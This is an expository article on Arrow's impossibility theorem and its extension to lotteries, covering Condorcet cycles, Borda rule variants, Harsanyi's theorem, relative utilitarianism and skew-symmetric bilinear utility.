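# Arrow's axioms and pairwise utilitarian aggregation over lotteries

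## Arrow's theorem of 1951 and the question it left about lotteries

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how to derive a group's preferences from those of its members. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, worked it out as a graduate student, published a first version in 1950, and presented it in a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, in 1951. The theorem concerns methods that take everyone's ranking of some options and return one ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and people may rank them however they like, the only methods that meet a few seemingly mild conditions are those under which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

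Arrow considered indivisible options, such as a candidate or a policy. Many choices also allow mixtures, such as a coin toss between two candidates or a budget split between two projects. Arrow wondered in passing what would happen to the paradox if such mixtures counted as options too. Brandl and Brandt (2017) gave an answer in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, published in *Econometrica* in 2020. They showed that if preferences over mixtures need not be transitive, exactly one rule that treats everyone alike satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

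### Rankings, profiles and Condorcet's cycle

Each person in a group ranks the same finite list of alternatives, possibly with ties. A ranking is complete (for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever weakly prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also weakly prefers *a* to *c*). A profile is the list of all individuals' preferences, and a social welfare function is a rule that turns every profile into one collective preference relation.

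Arrow required the rule to give a result for every profile. Three alternatives allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. He required this because a group may have to choose its rule before it knows what its members want. He allowed only rankings as input. He thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he saw no use for information about how strongly anyone prefers anything.

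Majority voting on each pair of alternatives is the obvious rule to try. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 how it can go wrong, and three voters are enough:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Person 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Person 3 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer *a* to *b*, persons 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, and persons 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*. The majority margin on each pair, which is the number who prefer one alternative minus the number who prefer the other, is 2 − 1 = 1. The collective preference is therefore cyclic, although no individual's preference is. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other alternative. Voting in stages does not help, because the outcome depends on the order of the stages. If the first vote is between *a* and *b*, *a* wins and then loses to *c*; if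 it is between *b* and *c*, *b* wins and then loses to *a*.

Condorcet and his contemporaries studied the properties of particular voting methods. Arrow instead started with a list of properties and asked which methods have them, so his result also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

### The axioms and the theorem

Pareto optimality requires that if everyone weakly prefers *p* to *q*, the collective does too, and that its preference is strict if anyone's is. If two members of a committee prefer the river site to the hill site and the third is indifferent, the committee must prefer the river site. Arrow's theorem needs only a weaker version, which applies when everyone strictly prefers *p* to *q*.

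Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires collective preferences over a set of options to depend only on individual preferences over that set. For example, whether a group prefers tea to coffee cannot depend on how its members rank cocoa. Majority voting satisfies IIA because it compares two alternatives by counting how many people prefer each one.

A rule is dictatorial if the collective preference always follows one particular person's strict preferences, whatever the others want. The simplest example is the rule that copies person 1's ranking. Anonymity requires the collective preference to stay the same when individuals exchange preferences, as when persons 1 and 2 swap ballots. This is a much stronger requirement than the absence of a dictator. For example, a committee of five in which the chair has two votes has no dictator, but it fails anonymity. A rule is Arrovian if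 it satisfies both Pareto optimality and IIA.

The theorem, in the form that has become standard and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, runs as follows. Suppose a finite group faces more than two alternatives. Then no social welfare function meets all of these conditions:

- it has a result for every possible profile of rankings;
- the collective preference is always itself a ranking, complete and transitive;
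- if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the collective;
- the collective preference between *x* and *y* depends only on individual preferences between *x* and *y*;
- nobody is a dictator.

Arrow's axioms do not require majority rule, or even equal treatment of individuals. Equal treatment, known as anonymity, excludes dictators, so the theorem also implies that no rule satisfying the other axioms can treat everyone alike.

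Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gives the original argument for two people and three alternatives. Suppose person 1 wins one dispute, meaning that 1 prefers *a* to *b*, 2 prefers *b* to *a*, and the collective preference is for *a*. By IIA, the same happens in every profile in which they disagree in this way over *a* and *b*. Now let person 1 rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and person 2 *b* over *c* over *a*. Collectively, *a* beats *b* because person 1 wins that dispute, and *b* beats *c* because both people prefer it. By transitivity, *a* beats *c*. But only person 1 prefers *a* to *c*, so by IIA person 1 wins every such dispute over that pair as well. Repeating the step with other rankings extends this result to all six ordered pairs, which makes person 1 a dictator. If there is no dictator, then, neither person can ever win a dispute, and every disagreement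 must end in collective indifference. Let person 1 now rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and person 2 *c* over *a* over *b*. Both prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* is collectively better than *b*. They disagree about *b* and *c*, so those two must tie, and by transitivity *a* is better than *c*. But they also disagree about *a* and *c*, so those two must tie as well, which is a contradiction.

The usual proof for larger groups uses Condorcet's profile again, with blocs in place of persons. A bloc is decisive if the collective preference follows it whenever its members agree. The whole group is decisive by the Pareto condition. Suppose a decisive bloc is split in two, with the first part ranking *a* over *b* over *c*, the second *c* over *a* over *b*, and everyone outside the bloc *b* over *c* over *a*. The bloc agrees on *a* over *b*, so that is the collective preference. If *a* is also collectively preferred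 to *c*, the first part has prevailed against everyone else. If not, *c* is at least as good as *a* and therefore better than *b*, so the second part has prevailed against everyone else. By Pareto and IIA, a part that prevails in this way on one pair is decisive on all pairs. Every decisive bloc of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive bloc, and repeating the argument leads to a single decisive person.

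Both proofs rely on transitivity throughout. It is also the only condition on the list that majority voting fails. Arrow built it into his definition of a social welfare function instead of stating it as a separate axiom, because he thought the collective preference should reflect rational choice. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this attributes to a group a property that belongs to individuals. In the second edition of his book, in 1963, Arrow gave a different reason, that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. He did not develop the idea, but the staged votes in Condorcet's example illustrate it.

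In a footnote to the 1950 article, Arrow called rationality the only one of his requirements for a satisfactory rule that seemed to him at all in dispute. He kept it because the consequences of dropping it looked so radical. Requiring transitivity only of strict collective preferences helps little if the other conditions are kept. The dictator is replaced by a group, of whatever size, that prevails when its members agree, and each member holds a veto.

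### Borda's rule, read in two ways

The other condition in question is IIA, and the rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781 shows why it matters. The Borda rule ranks alternatives by how many pairwise comparisons they win, summed over all individuals and opponents. With four alternatives, each individual's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0.

Arrow gave a cautionary example of a rule of this type. With the letters changed, persons 1 and 2 rank *a* over *b* over *c* over *d*, and person 3 ranks *c* over *d* over *a* over *b*. The table gives the Borda scores for all four alternatives, then the scores recalculated after some are removed.

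| Alternatives in the count | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| without *b* | 4 | – | 4 | 1 |
| without *b* and *d* | 2 | – | 1 | – |

When all the candidates run, *a* wins. If *b* withdraws, *a* ties with *c* for first place, even though every voter prefers *a* to *b*. If *d*, now in last place, also withdraws, *c* no longer wins.

Arrow presented this as a failure of IIA, but critics have pointed out that IIA compares different profiles, whereas here everyone's ranking stays the same and only the set of available alternatives changes. The same difficulty affects the story he told to motivate the axiom, about a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. Not everyone accepts the criticism, but most of the confusion clears up once we distinguish two Borda rules that fail in different ways, as Amartya Sen did in 1977 and Brandl and Brandt do after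 him.

The "narrow" Borda rule counts points only among the feasible alternatives, as in the table. It respects IIA in the sense that the choice from a set depends only on preferences within that set. However, it makes *c* a winner from {*a*, *c*, *d*} but not from {*a*, *c*}, and no single collective preference relation, transitive or not, can produce both choices.

The "broad" rule counts points once, over all conceivable alternatives, and then chooses the feasible alternative with the highest score. Every choice now follows from a transitive ranking, and withdrawing an alternative does not change how the others are ranked, so *a* still beats *c* by 7 to 5 when *b* is withdrawn. But the rule violates IIA. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 come to rank *b* last of the four, while person 3 moves *b* up one place, above *a*. Nobody has changed how they rank *a*, *c* and *d* relative to one another.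 Yet *a* now scores 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and *c* scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the collective preference between them has reversed. If *b* is unavailable, the supporters of *a* can fairly object to this reversal.

Arrow's theorem implies that, if profiles are unrestricted, every non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity must fail at one of these two points. Some economists would give up IIA without much regret. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, calls the axiom unjustifiably stringent. He grants that in elections it stops a candidate from spoiling another's chances by splitting the vote, but argues that a weaker condition does this too. He objects that full IIA prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, which may be indicated by the number of alternatives they rank between the two. He shows that only the Borda rule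 satisfies a modified IIA together with several other axioms. The argument has force if one infers intensities from rankings, but in the example above it would mean treating opinions about *b* as evidence about *a* and *c*, which some people will find hard to accept. This approach changes an axiom and keeps the same alternatives.

### Lotteries, and Arrow's remark

One can also keep the axioms and add more alternatives. A lottery, or mixture, assigns each alternative a share, and the shares add to 1. The mixture ½*a* + ½*b* gives half to *a* and half to *b*. If the shares are probabilities, this is a coin toss; if they are shares of time, the group does *a* on one day and *b* on the next; if they are shares of money, each project gets half the budget. A single alternative counts as the lottery that gives it a share of 1. An outcome is divisible when every mixture of the alternatives is also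 an available outcome. The group in Condorcet's example then has infinitely many options instead of three. One can picture them as the points of a triangle with *a*, *b* and *c* at its corners.

The axioms carry over to lotteries with little change. Anonymity stays the same, and Pareto optimality now applies to any two lotteries. IIA, as Brandl and Brandt formulate it, now requires that collective preferences among the lotteries over some set of alternatives depend only on individual preferences among those lotteries.

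A person's ranking of the alternatives does not by itself determine their preferences over lotteries. Of two people who rank *a* over *b* over *c*, as person 1 does in Condorcet's profile, one could prefer *b* for certain and the other an even chance of *a* and *c*. So either the profile must contain more than rankings, or we need a principle for deriving preferences over lotteries from rankings.

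Adding lotteries does not by itself resolve the paradox. The original alternatives are still among the options, as lotteries that give one alternative probability 1, and people can still rank them in any way. If the collective preference has to be transitive over all lotteries, it has to be transitive over these, so Arrow's theorem still applies to them. For lotteries to make a difference, the notion of rational preference has to change too.

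Arrow saw this possibility in his 1951 book (pages 20 and 21), before anyone had worked on it. In a passage that Brandl and Brandt quote at length, he observed that someone who can choose between two options may also be able to choose a lottery over them: "we cannot exclude any probability distribution over those two choices". He thought nobody could foresee exactly what notion of rationality would account for this, or what it would mean for the theory of social choice. But he pointed out that a broader concept of rationality might resolve the paradox he was about to discuss. He added that many writers considered a one-dimensional ordering of all alternatives indispensable to economics, and that he could find no logical necessity for it.

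This is only a conjecture. Arrow did not say what the broader concept was, offered no rule that would satisfy it, and went on to prove his theorem for orderings. Still, the passage distinguishes a cyclic collective preference from the absence of a best option, which occur together in Condorcet's example. The cycle leaves the group without a best option when it can choose only *a*, *b* or *c*. Allowing lotteries adds other options, including the lottery that gives each alternative a probability of one third, which by construction favours none of the three voters. Whether the group should prefer that lottery to *a* depends on how its members compare lotteries and on how a rule combines their comparisons. Do Arrow's axioms, applied to lotteries, allow no acceptable rule for combining them, exactly one, or several?

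## 1955 to 1999: expected utility gives a sum of utilities or an impossibility, depending on the axioms

The first economists to combine people's preferences over lotteries took their idea of rationality from a 1944 book on game theory by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A person has expected-utility preferences if we can give each alternative a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose someone's utilities for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.6 and 0. An even chance of *a* and *c* has an average utility of 0.5, so this person prefers getting *b* for certain. Someone with utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 ranks the alternatives in the same order but prefers the even chance.

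Such numbers exist if the person's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence. Continuity means roughly that a small enough change in the shares never overturns a strict preference. Independence means that the person prefers *p* to *q* exactly when they prefer a coin toss between *p* and a third lottery *r* to a toss of the same coin between *q* and *r*. The usual argument for independence is that if the coin comes up for *r*, both tosses give the same thing, so only the other side of the coin should matter.

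The zero and unit of a person's utilities are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because adding the same amount to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any comparison between lotteries. But the person's preferences between lotteries determine where the utility of *b* lies between those of *c* and *a*. For the first person above, it is six-tenths of the way from *c* to *a*, because that person is indifferent between *b* and a lottery that gives *a* with probability 0.6 and *c* with probability 0.4.

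### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s many economists had given up adding one person's utility to another's. Critics had discredited the idea of welfare as a sum of utilities measurable by intuition, and Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a function of any form, which people could choose to suit their own ethical or political values. In his 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, John Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to bring the sum back. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe him as going against the prevailing view. His work did not obviously belong to welfare economics or to social choice theory, and researchers in both fields took time to recognize how much it had changed them.

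Suppose that every individual has expected-utility preferences and that the collective preference is of the same kind. Suppose also that whenever all individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. Harsanyi's theorem states that collective utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

*u*₀(*p*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*p*) + *k*

Here *u*₁(*p*) is the first person's average utility from the lottery *p*, and *w*₁ is that person's weight. The assumptions so far allow negative weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a version of the theorem in which all weights are positive. It assumes full Pareto optimality and that, for each person, there are two lotteries such that everyone else is indifferent between them but that person is not. Once the utility functions are chosen, only one set of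 weights fits them in this version.

The proof lists each individual's expected utility from a lottery. If two lotteries produce the same list, every individual is indifferent between them, and so is the collective. Collective utility therefore depends only on the list. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each individual a utility halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and the same holds for the collective, because all of them have expected-utility preferences. So the list halfway between two others must have a collective utility halfway between theirs, and the same reasoning applies to every other mixture. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. For example, if the lists (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give collective utilities of 0, 2 and 3, then (½, ½) must give 2.5, and the weights are 2 and 3.

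The theorem does not determine the weights, and it deals with only one profile of preferences at a time. If one person's preferences change, the theorem applies again, and everyone's weights may be different. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe two ways a planner could use this freedom. The planner might consider preferring *a* to *b* bad taste and give almost no weight to anyone with that preference. Or the planner might protect minorities by giving extra weight to anyone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. Both policies are compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions, although neither is what people usually mean by utilitarianism.

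Amartya Sen objected to reading the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism partly because he wanted weights that do not depend on the utilities to be added. Mongin (1994) agrees in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Classical utilitarianism counts everyone equally, and the natural way to express this is anonymity, which compares a profile with another in which people have exchanged preferences. A theorem about a single profile cannot include anonymity or IIA.

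### Samuelson's conjecture

Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's theorem would still hold if individuals and the collective all had expected-utility preferences. Arrow's theorem still applies to the alternatives themselves, so one person's strict preferences among them must prevail, but that person's strict preferences over lotteries might not. Arrow's result might also have depended on using only rankings, which omit the extra information in utilities.

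Sen examined this second possibility in Theorem 8*2 of his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. He considered rules that start from utility functions and return a complete and transitive collective preference. For such rules, IIA requires the collective preference between *x* and *y* to depend only on people's utilities for *x* and *y*. Adding up utilities satisfies this condition. But if the zero and the unit of each person's utilities are arbitrary, a rule should not depend on them. Sen therefore also required the collective preference to stay the same when each person's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, where these numbers can differ between people.

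With this requirement, the utilities carry no more information than rankings. Suppose that someone has utilities of 1 for *x* and 0.9 for *y* in one profile, and of 1 and 0 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 10 and subtracting 9 gives 1 and 0, so this person's utilities for *x* and *y* are now the same in both profiles. The rescaling cannot affect the collective preference. Rescaling each person's utilities in this way shows that only the direction of each person's preference between *x* and *y* can matter. This is Arrow's version of IIA, so his theorem applies and there is a dictator. The argument works because each person's utilities have two free parameters, the zero and the unit, which can be chosen to match any two utilities in the same order, but not any three.

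Sen's theorem allows people to have any utility function over the options. Expected utility excludes most functions over lotteries, but Mongin showed in 1994 that the theorem still holds for the rest. In his version, IIA applies to any two lotteries, there must be at least three alternatives, and the collective preference need only be complete and transitive. IIA and Pareto optimality again reduce the problem to comparing lists of utilities. Sen's requirement then implies that whenever two weighted sums differ, the collective prefers the lottery with the larger one. Suppose that two people had positive weights and disagreed about a pair of lotteries, and that the weighted sum was larger for the first person's choice. Multiplying the second person's utilities by a large enough number would make the sum larger for the other lottery. Since a change of unit must not affect the collective preference,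 only one person can have a positive weight, and that person's strict preferences over lotteries prevail. According to Brandl and Brandt, Michel Le Breton had already used another method in 1986 to obtain an impossibility with the same kind of IIA.

This version of IIA is demanding because it treats any two lotteries as a possible set of options. Brandl and Brandt think it more natural to apply the axiom only to sets containing all lotteries over some of the alternatives, since it is usually an alternative that becomes unavailable. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, had already proved an impossibility with this weaker IIA. They made a stronger assumption about the collective preference, that it is an expected-utility preference, and they needed at least four alternatives. They also reached a stronger conclusion, that the collective preference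 over all lotteries must be identical to one person's.

With three alternatives a little more is possible, at least if Pareto optimality applies only when everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another. A rule could follow person 1's ranking of *a*, *b* and *c* but let person 2 influence how close *b*'s utility is to that of the top alternative. Person 2's influence doesn't show up with only two alternatives, because preferences over lotteries between them depend only on which is better.

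Schmeidler and Kalai report that Samuelson's conjecture is true with a continuity axiom and false without one. According to Brandl and Brandt, Hylland (1980) pointed out in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* that continuity is unnecessary. These statements conflict unless Hylland's version differs in some other way.

| Result | IIA applies to | The collective preference must be |
|---|---|---|
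| Sen, 1970 | any two options | complete and transitive |
| Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977 | all lotteries over any given set of alternatives | an expected-utility preference |
| Hylland, 1980 | the same | the same, without the added continuity axiom |
| Mongin, 1994 | any two lotteries | complete and transitive |

So Samuelson was broadly right. With expected-utility preferences, the only anonymous rule that satisfies the axioms is approval voting, for people who sort the alternatives into just two classes, good and bad.

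Mongin also derived a weighted sum of utilities by letting the rule depend on the zero and unit of each person's utility scale. He kept IIA for any two lotteries, and required the collective to have expected-utility preferences and to be indifferent whenever all individuals are. The weights are the same for every profile, which meets Sen's objection to Harsanyi. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal across people.

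Mongin makes a drawback of this result explicit. Once collective preferences depend only on lists of utilities, requiring them to satisfy independence amounts to allowing comparisons between one person's gain and another's loss. Brandl and Brandt point out that this also makes IIA a much weaker condition, because the utilities of two lotteries now indicate how strongly each person prefers one to the other.

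### A sum that violates IIA

A rule that starts from preferences must set a zero and a unit for each person before it can add utilities. An obvious choice is to give each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. In the following two-person example from Brandl and Brandt, only person 1's utility for *b* changes.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
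| Person 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 1 after the change | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **New sum** | 4/3 | 3/2 | 0 |

At first the collective prefers *a* to *b*, by 4/3 to 1. After the change it prefers *b* to *a*, by 3/2 to 4/3. Yet person 1 still prefers *a* to *b*, person 2 still prefers *b* to *a*, and neither has changed their mind about any lottery between the two. The collective preference reverses because person 1, who used to be indifferent between *b* and *c*, is now indifferent between *b* and an even chance of *a* and *c*.

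One can see this reversal as a virtue. Replacing *a* with *b* used to lower person 1's utility as much as replacing *a* with the worst alternative, and now it lowers it half as much, so it seems reasonable for person 2 to get their way. But this argument depends on *c*, which might not be available. If we ignored *c* and set the scales using *a* and *b* alone, person 1 would have utilities of 1 and 0 and person 2 of 0 and 1, and the result would be a tie both before and after the change. The same choice arises for the Borda rule, which can count all conceivable alternatives or only the feasible ones.

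### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They accept that IIA must be dropped if preferences are to show how strongly people feel, since the evidence of that comes from comparisons with other alternatives. They describe most of the weakening as no longer requiring the collective preference to stay the same when only the intensity of people's preferences changes.

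Their substitute for IIA is independence of redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if there is some lottery over the others that everyone considers exactly as good. Suppose we add *d* to the first profile in the table, and both people are indifferent between *d* and an even chance of *a* and *c*. Then *d* has a utility of 1/2 for person 1 and 1/6 for person 2. The new axiom requires collective preferences over lotteries among *a*, *b* and *c* to be the same with or without *d*. Relative utilitarianism satisfies it because a redundant alternative is never anyone's only best or only worst one, so removing it doesn't change anyone's utility scale. In the example that violated IIA, *c* is not redundant, because person 2 considers it worse than both *a* and *b*, and hence worse than every lottery between them.

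Whether this is still a version of Arrow's condition is a matter of taste. Arrow wanted to exclude the influence of unavailable alternatives, but the weaker axiom excludes only the influence of alternatives that everyone agrees add nothing new, and these are likely to be rare.

Börgers and Choo give a simpler derivation, based on the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting their best alternative against another's. They assume Pareto optimality and three further axioms. The first makes the rate between two people depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out special protection for minorities. The second, a form of independence of redundant alternatives, rules out giving less weight to people with bad taste. The third, anonymity, then makes all the weights equal. Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people.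 The factor of six is purely a mathematical requirement, though they note that there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. The proof also leaves out some profiles, and they do not know whether a natural set of axioms would cover every profile.

The rule is also not continuous. Börgers and Choo consider three alternatives, to which one person assigns utilities of 1, 0.5 + ε and 0 and another assigns 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The sums are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For every positive ε, however small, the collective strictly prefers the second alternative, but at ε = 0 it is indifferent among all lotteries. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no continuous rule for expected-utility preferences can both be anonymous and respect unanimity. Dhillon and Mertens therefore had to use a more intricate notion of continuity.

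### Do these sums measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being. Sen argued in 1976 that Harsanyi's sum need not be related to it, and John Weymark formalised the argument in 1991. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern only which of two lotteries a person prefers. Their utility function is a convenient way to record these preferences, but any increasing transformation of it, such as its cube, ranks the lotteries in the same order. The axioms don't imply that the convenient version is the one that measures the person's well-being.

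Even if well-being is measurable, Harsanyi's sum can rank policies differently from total well-being. Suppose that two cautious people evaluate lotteries by the expected square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. Total well-being is higher under the first policy, by 9 to 8. With equal weights, however, Harsanyi's sum favours the second, because the square roots add up to 3 under the first policy and 4 under the second.

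Harsanyi thought that choices under risk reveal what matters to people. As Mongin quotes him, we estimate these utilities from behaviour under uncertainty, but the real purpose is to measure the relative importance a person assigns to different alternatives. If I would give up *b* for a 60 per cent chance of *a* and a 40 per cent chance of *c*, but not for a 50 per cent chance of each, that seems to show something about how much I value *b*. But it may also show how much I dislike taking risks, and my choices alone are not enough to separate the two. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that inferring strength of preference from these utilities was a fallacy, and most decision theorists have agreed with them. Mongin concludes that the inference does not follow logically and that the evidence is mostly unfavourable, so only a value judgement could justify it.

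Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by arguing that if a utilitarian ranking of riskless options can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets his conditions, then his theorem does evaluate those options by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. In the example above, no such extension exists if well-being can vary freely, because no weighted sum of square roots always agrees with total well-being. A utilitarian who cares about total well-being would then have to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, and Sen's supporters can say that this had been their point.

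Karni and Weymark explicitly supply the missing value judgement by stipulating that, for social evaluation, differences on the 0-to-1 scale measure how much each person gains or loses. They also add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's assumptions. If one person prefers *p* to *q*, another prefers *q* to *p* equally strongly on this scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then the collective must be indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective uses a weighted sum, so it can be indifferent in such a case only if the two people have the same weight. This derives relative utilitarianism from a single profile, which Mongin had thought impossible.

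The stipulation treats everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, even if they are not. Someone who barely cares about the outcome has the same range, from 0 to 1, as someone whose livelihood depends on it. Karni and Weymark regard this as an ethical principle, not a fact, and admit that their arguments for measuring strength of preference this way are contentious. Börgers and Choo use the weights only to describe how a planner's choices trade one person's interests against another's, and leave open whether the planner ought to choose that way.

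Both sides of this dispute can assume expected utility, but that assumption is also open to question. Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that reasonable people violate independence, and Brandl and Brandt cite considerable experimental evidence that people do so systematically. Independence is even harder to defend for the collective preference. If two people want the same indivisible good and the collective is indifferent about who gets it, independence requires the collective to be indifferent between giving the good to one of them outright and tossing a coin for it. Many people would say that the coin toss is fairer.

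## 1965 to 1999: preferences over lotteries that may be cyclic

Critics of expected utility theory questioned transitivity as well as independence. The main defence of transitivity had always been practical. A group that has to choose needs a best option, meaning one to which it prefers no other. If any finite list of options might turn out to be the feasible one, a best option is guaranteed only if the group's preference has no cycles. Ruling out cycles is a weaker requirement than transitivity, but adopting it instead does little to avoid Arrow's theorem. Sen concluded in 1995 that arbitrary power remains "in one form or another" as long as cycles are forbidden.

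All of this holds for finite lists. A convex set of lotteries, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, is infinite, and it can have a best option even when the preference is cyclic.

### Best options without transitivity

Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that a continuous and convex preference has a best option in every non-empty, closed and convex set of lotteries. Convexity means that a lottery that is better than both *q* and *r* is better than every mixture of them, and likewise for "worse than", "at least as good as" and "at most as good as".

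A standard proof starts by assuming that every lottery in the set is worse than some other lottery in it. By continuity, we can pick finitely many lotteries such that each lottery in the set is worse than at least one of them. We map each lottery *p* to a mixture of the chosen lotteries that are better than *p*, with shares that vary continuously with *p*. By convexity, this mixture is better than *p*. But by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a set into itself leaves some point fixed. That point would be a lottery better than itself, which is impossible. The proof does not use transitivity.

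Convexity, however, is essential. Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1969 that simple majority voting between lotteries may leave no best one. Condorcet's three voters provide an example. Suppose a lottery gives *b* a positive share, and that share is moved to *a*. Persons 1 and 3, who rank *a* above *b*, prefer the result. In the same way, a majority always prefers to move *c*'s share to *b*, and *a*'s share to *c*. Every lottery gives a positive share to at least one of the three, so a majority always prefers some other lottery. The equal lottery ⅓*a* + ⅓*b* + ⅓*c* loses to ⅔*a* + ⅓*c*, to ⅓*a* + ⅔*b* and to ⅓*b* + ⅔*c*. If the majority preference were convex, an equal mixture of these three winners would also beat the equal lottery, but that mixture is the equal lottery itself. Majority voting between lotteries therefore does not produce a convex preference, and allowing lotteries helps a group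 only if it also has a suitable way of comparing them.

A drawback of convexity is that if the collective is indifferent between *q* and *r*, it must also be indifferent between *q* and any mixture of the two. This indifference seemed unfair in the example of the indivisible good. Sonnenschein's proof requires only the part of convexity that concerns better lotteries, which would allow a preference for tossing the coin, but the results below require all of convexity.

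### Choices from sets that shrink or merge

Finding a best option is of little use if the choice changes erratically with the options available. Sen had studied two conditions that rule this out. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two sets combined. Sen showed in 1971 that, for finite sets of options, choices meet both conditions exactly when the chosen options are always the best ones under some fixed preference, which cannot have cycles.

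Brandl and Brandt prove a counterpart for lotteries. Merging two convex sets now means taking all the lotteries in either of them and all their mixtures. If *S*(*X*) is what the group chooses from *X*, and *X* and *Y* overlap, the two conditions together amount to

*S*(*X*) ∩ *S*(*Y*) = *S*(*X* and *Y* merged) ∩ *X* ∩ *Y*.

Choices satisfy this exactly when they maximise some continuous and convex preference, which may be cyclic. The theorem assumes that choices respond continuously to the feasible set, and that a group choosing among the mixtures of two lotteries either picks one of the two or considers all the mixtures equally good. The second assumption again excludes anyone who likes a coin toss for its own sake.

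The narrow Borda rule fails contraction, since in Arrow's example *c* stops being a winner once *d* withdraws. A group that maximises a cyclic but convex preference never violates contraction. However, two lotteries may both be best in a small set while only one of them is best in a larger set. Ruling this out requires a stronger form of expansion, which implies transitivity. Much of what people want from transitivity is therefore possible without it when every mixture is available.

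### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn described a large family of such preferences. Where von Neumann and Morgenstern give each alternative a number, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility gives one to each pair. The number φ(*a*, *b*) is positive if the person prefers *a* to *b*, negative if they prefer *b* to *a*, and zero if they are indifferent. For two lotteries *p* and *q*, one averages over all pairs of alternatives they might produce when drawn independently:

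φ(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*b*) φ(*a*, *b*), with φ(*p*, *q*) = −φ(*q*, *p*).

The person prefers *p* to *q* when φ(*p*, *q*) is positive. Multiplying every value of φ by the same positive factor doesn't change the person's preferences. Preferences can be cyclic even among the alternatives, for instance if φ(*a*, *b*), φ(*b*, *c*) and φ(*c*, *a*) all equal 1.

The extra freedom allows some of the behaviour that conflicts with expected utility theory. Suppose φ(*a*, *b*) = 1, φ(*b*, *c*) = 5 and φ(*a*, *c*) = 7, and consider two choices.

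| | First lottery | Second lottery | φ(first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | *b* for certain | 0.8*a* + 0.2*c* | 0.2 |
| Choice 2 | 0.25*b* + 0.75*c* | 0.2*a* + 0.8*c* | −0.1 |

This person takes the sure thing in choice 1 and the long shot on *a* in choice 2. This combination violates independence, because the lotteries in choice 2 are those in choice 1, each mixed with a 75 per cent chance of *c*. It fits the certainty effect that Brandl (2018) describes in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, where people mind losing certainty more than a slight reduction in a moderate chance. The reversal arises because 7 is more than 1 + 5. One can read the surplus as regret at getting *c* when one could have had *a*. For lotteries drawn independently, SSB utility does coincide with the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in the same year.

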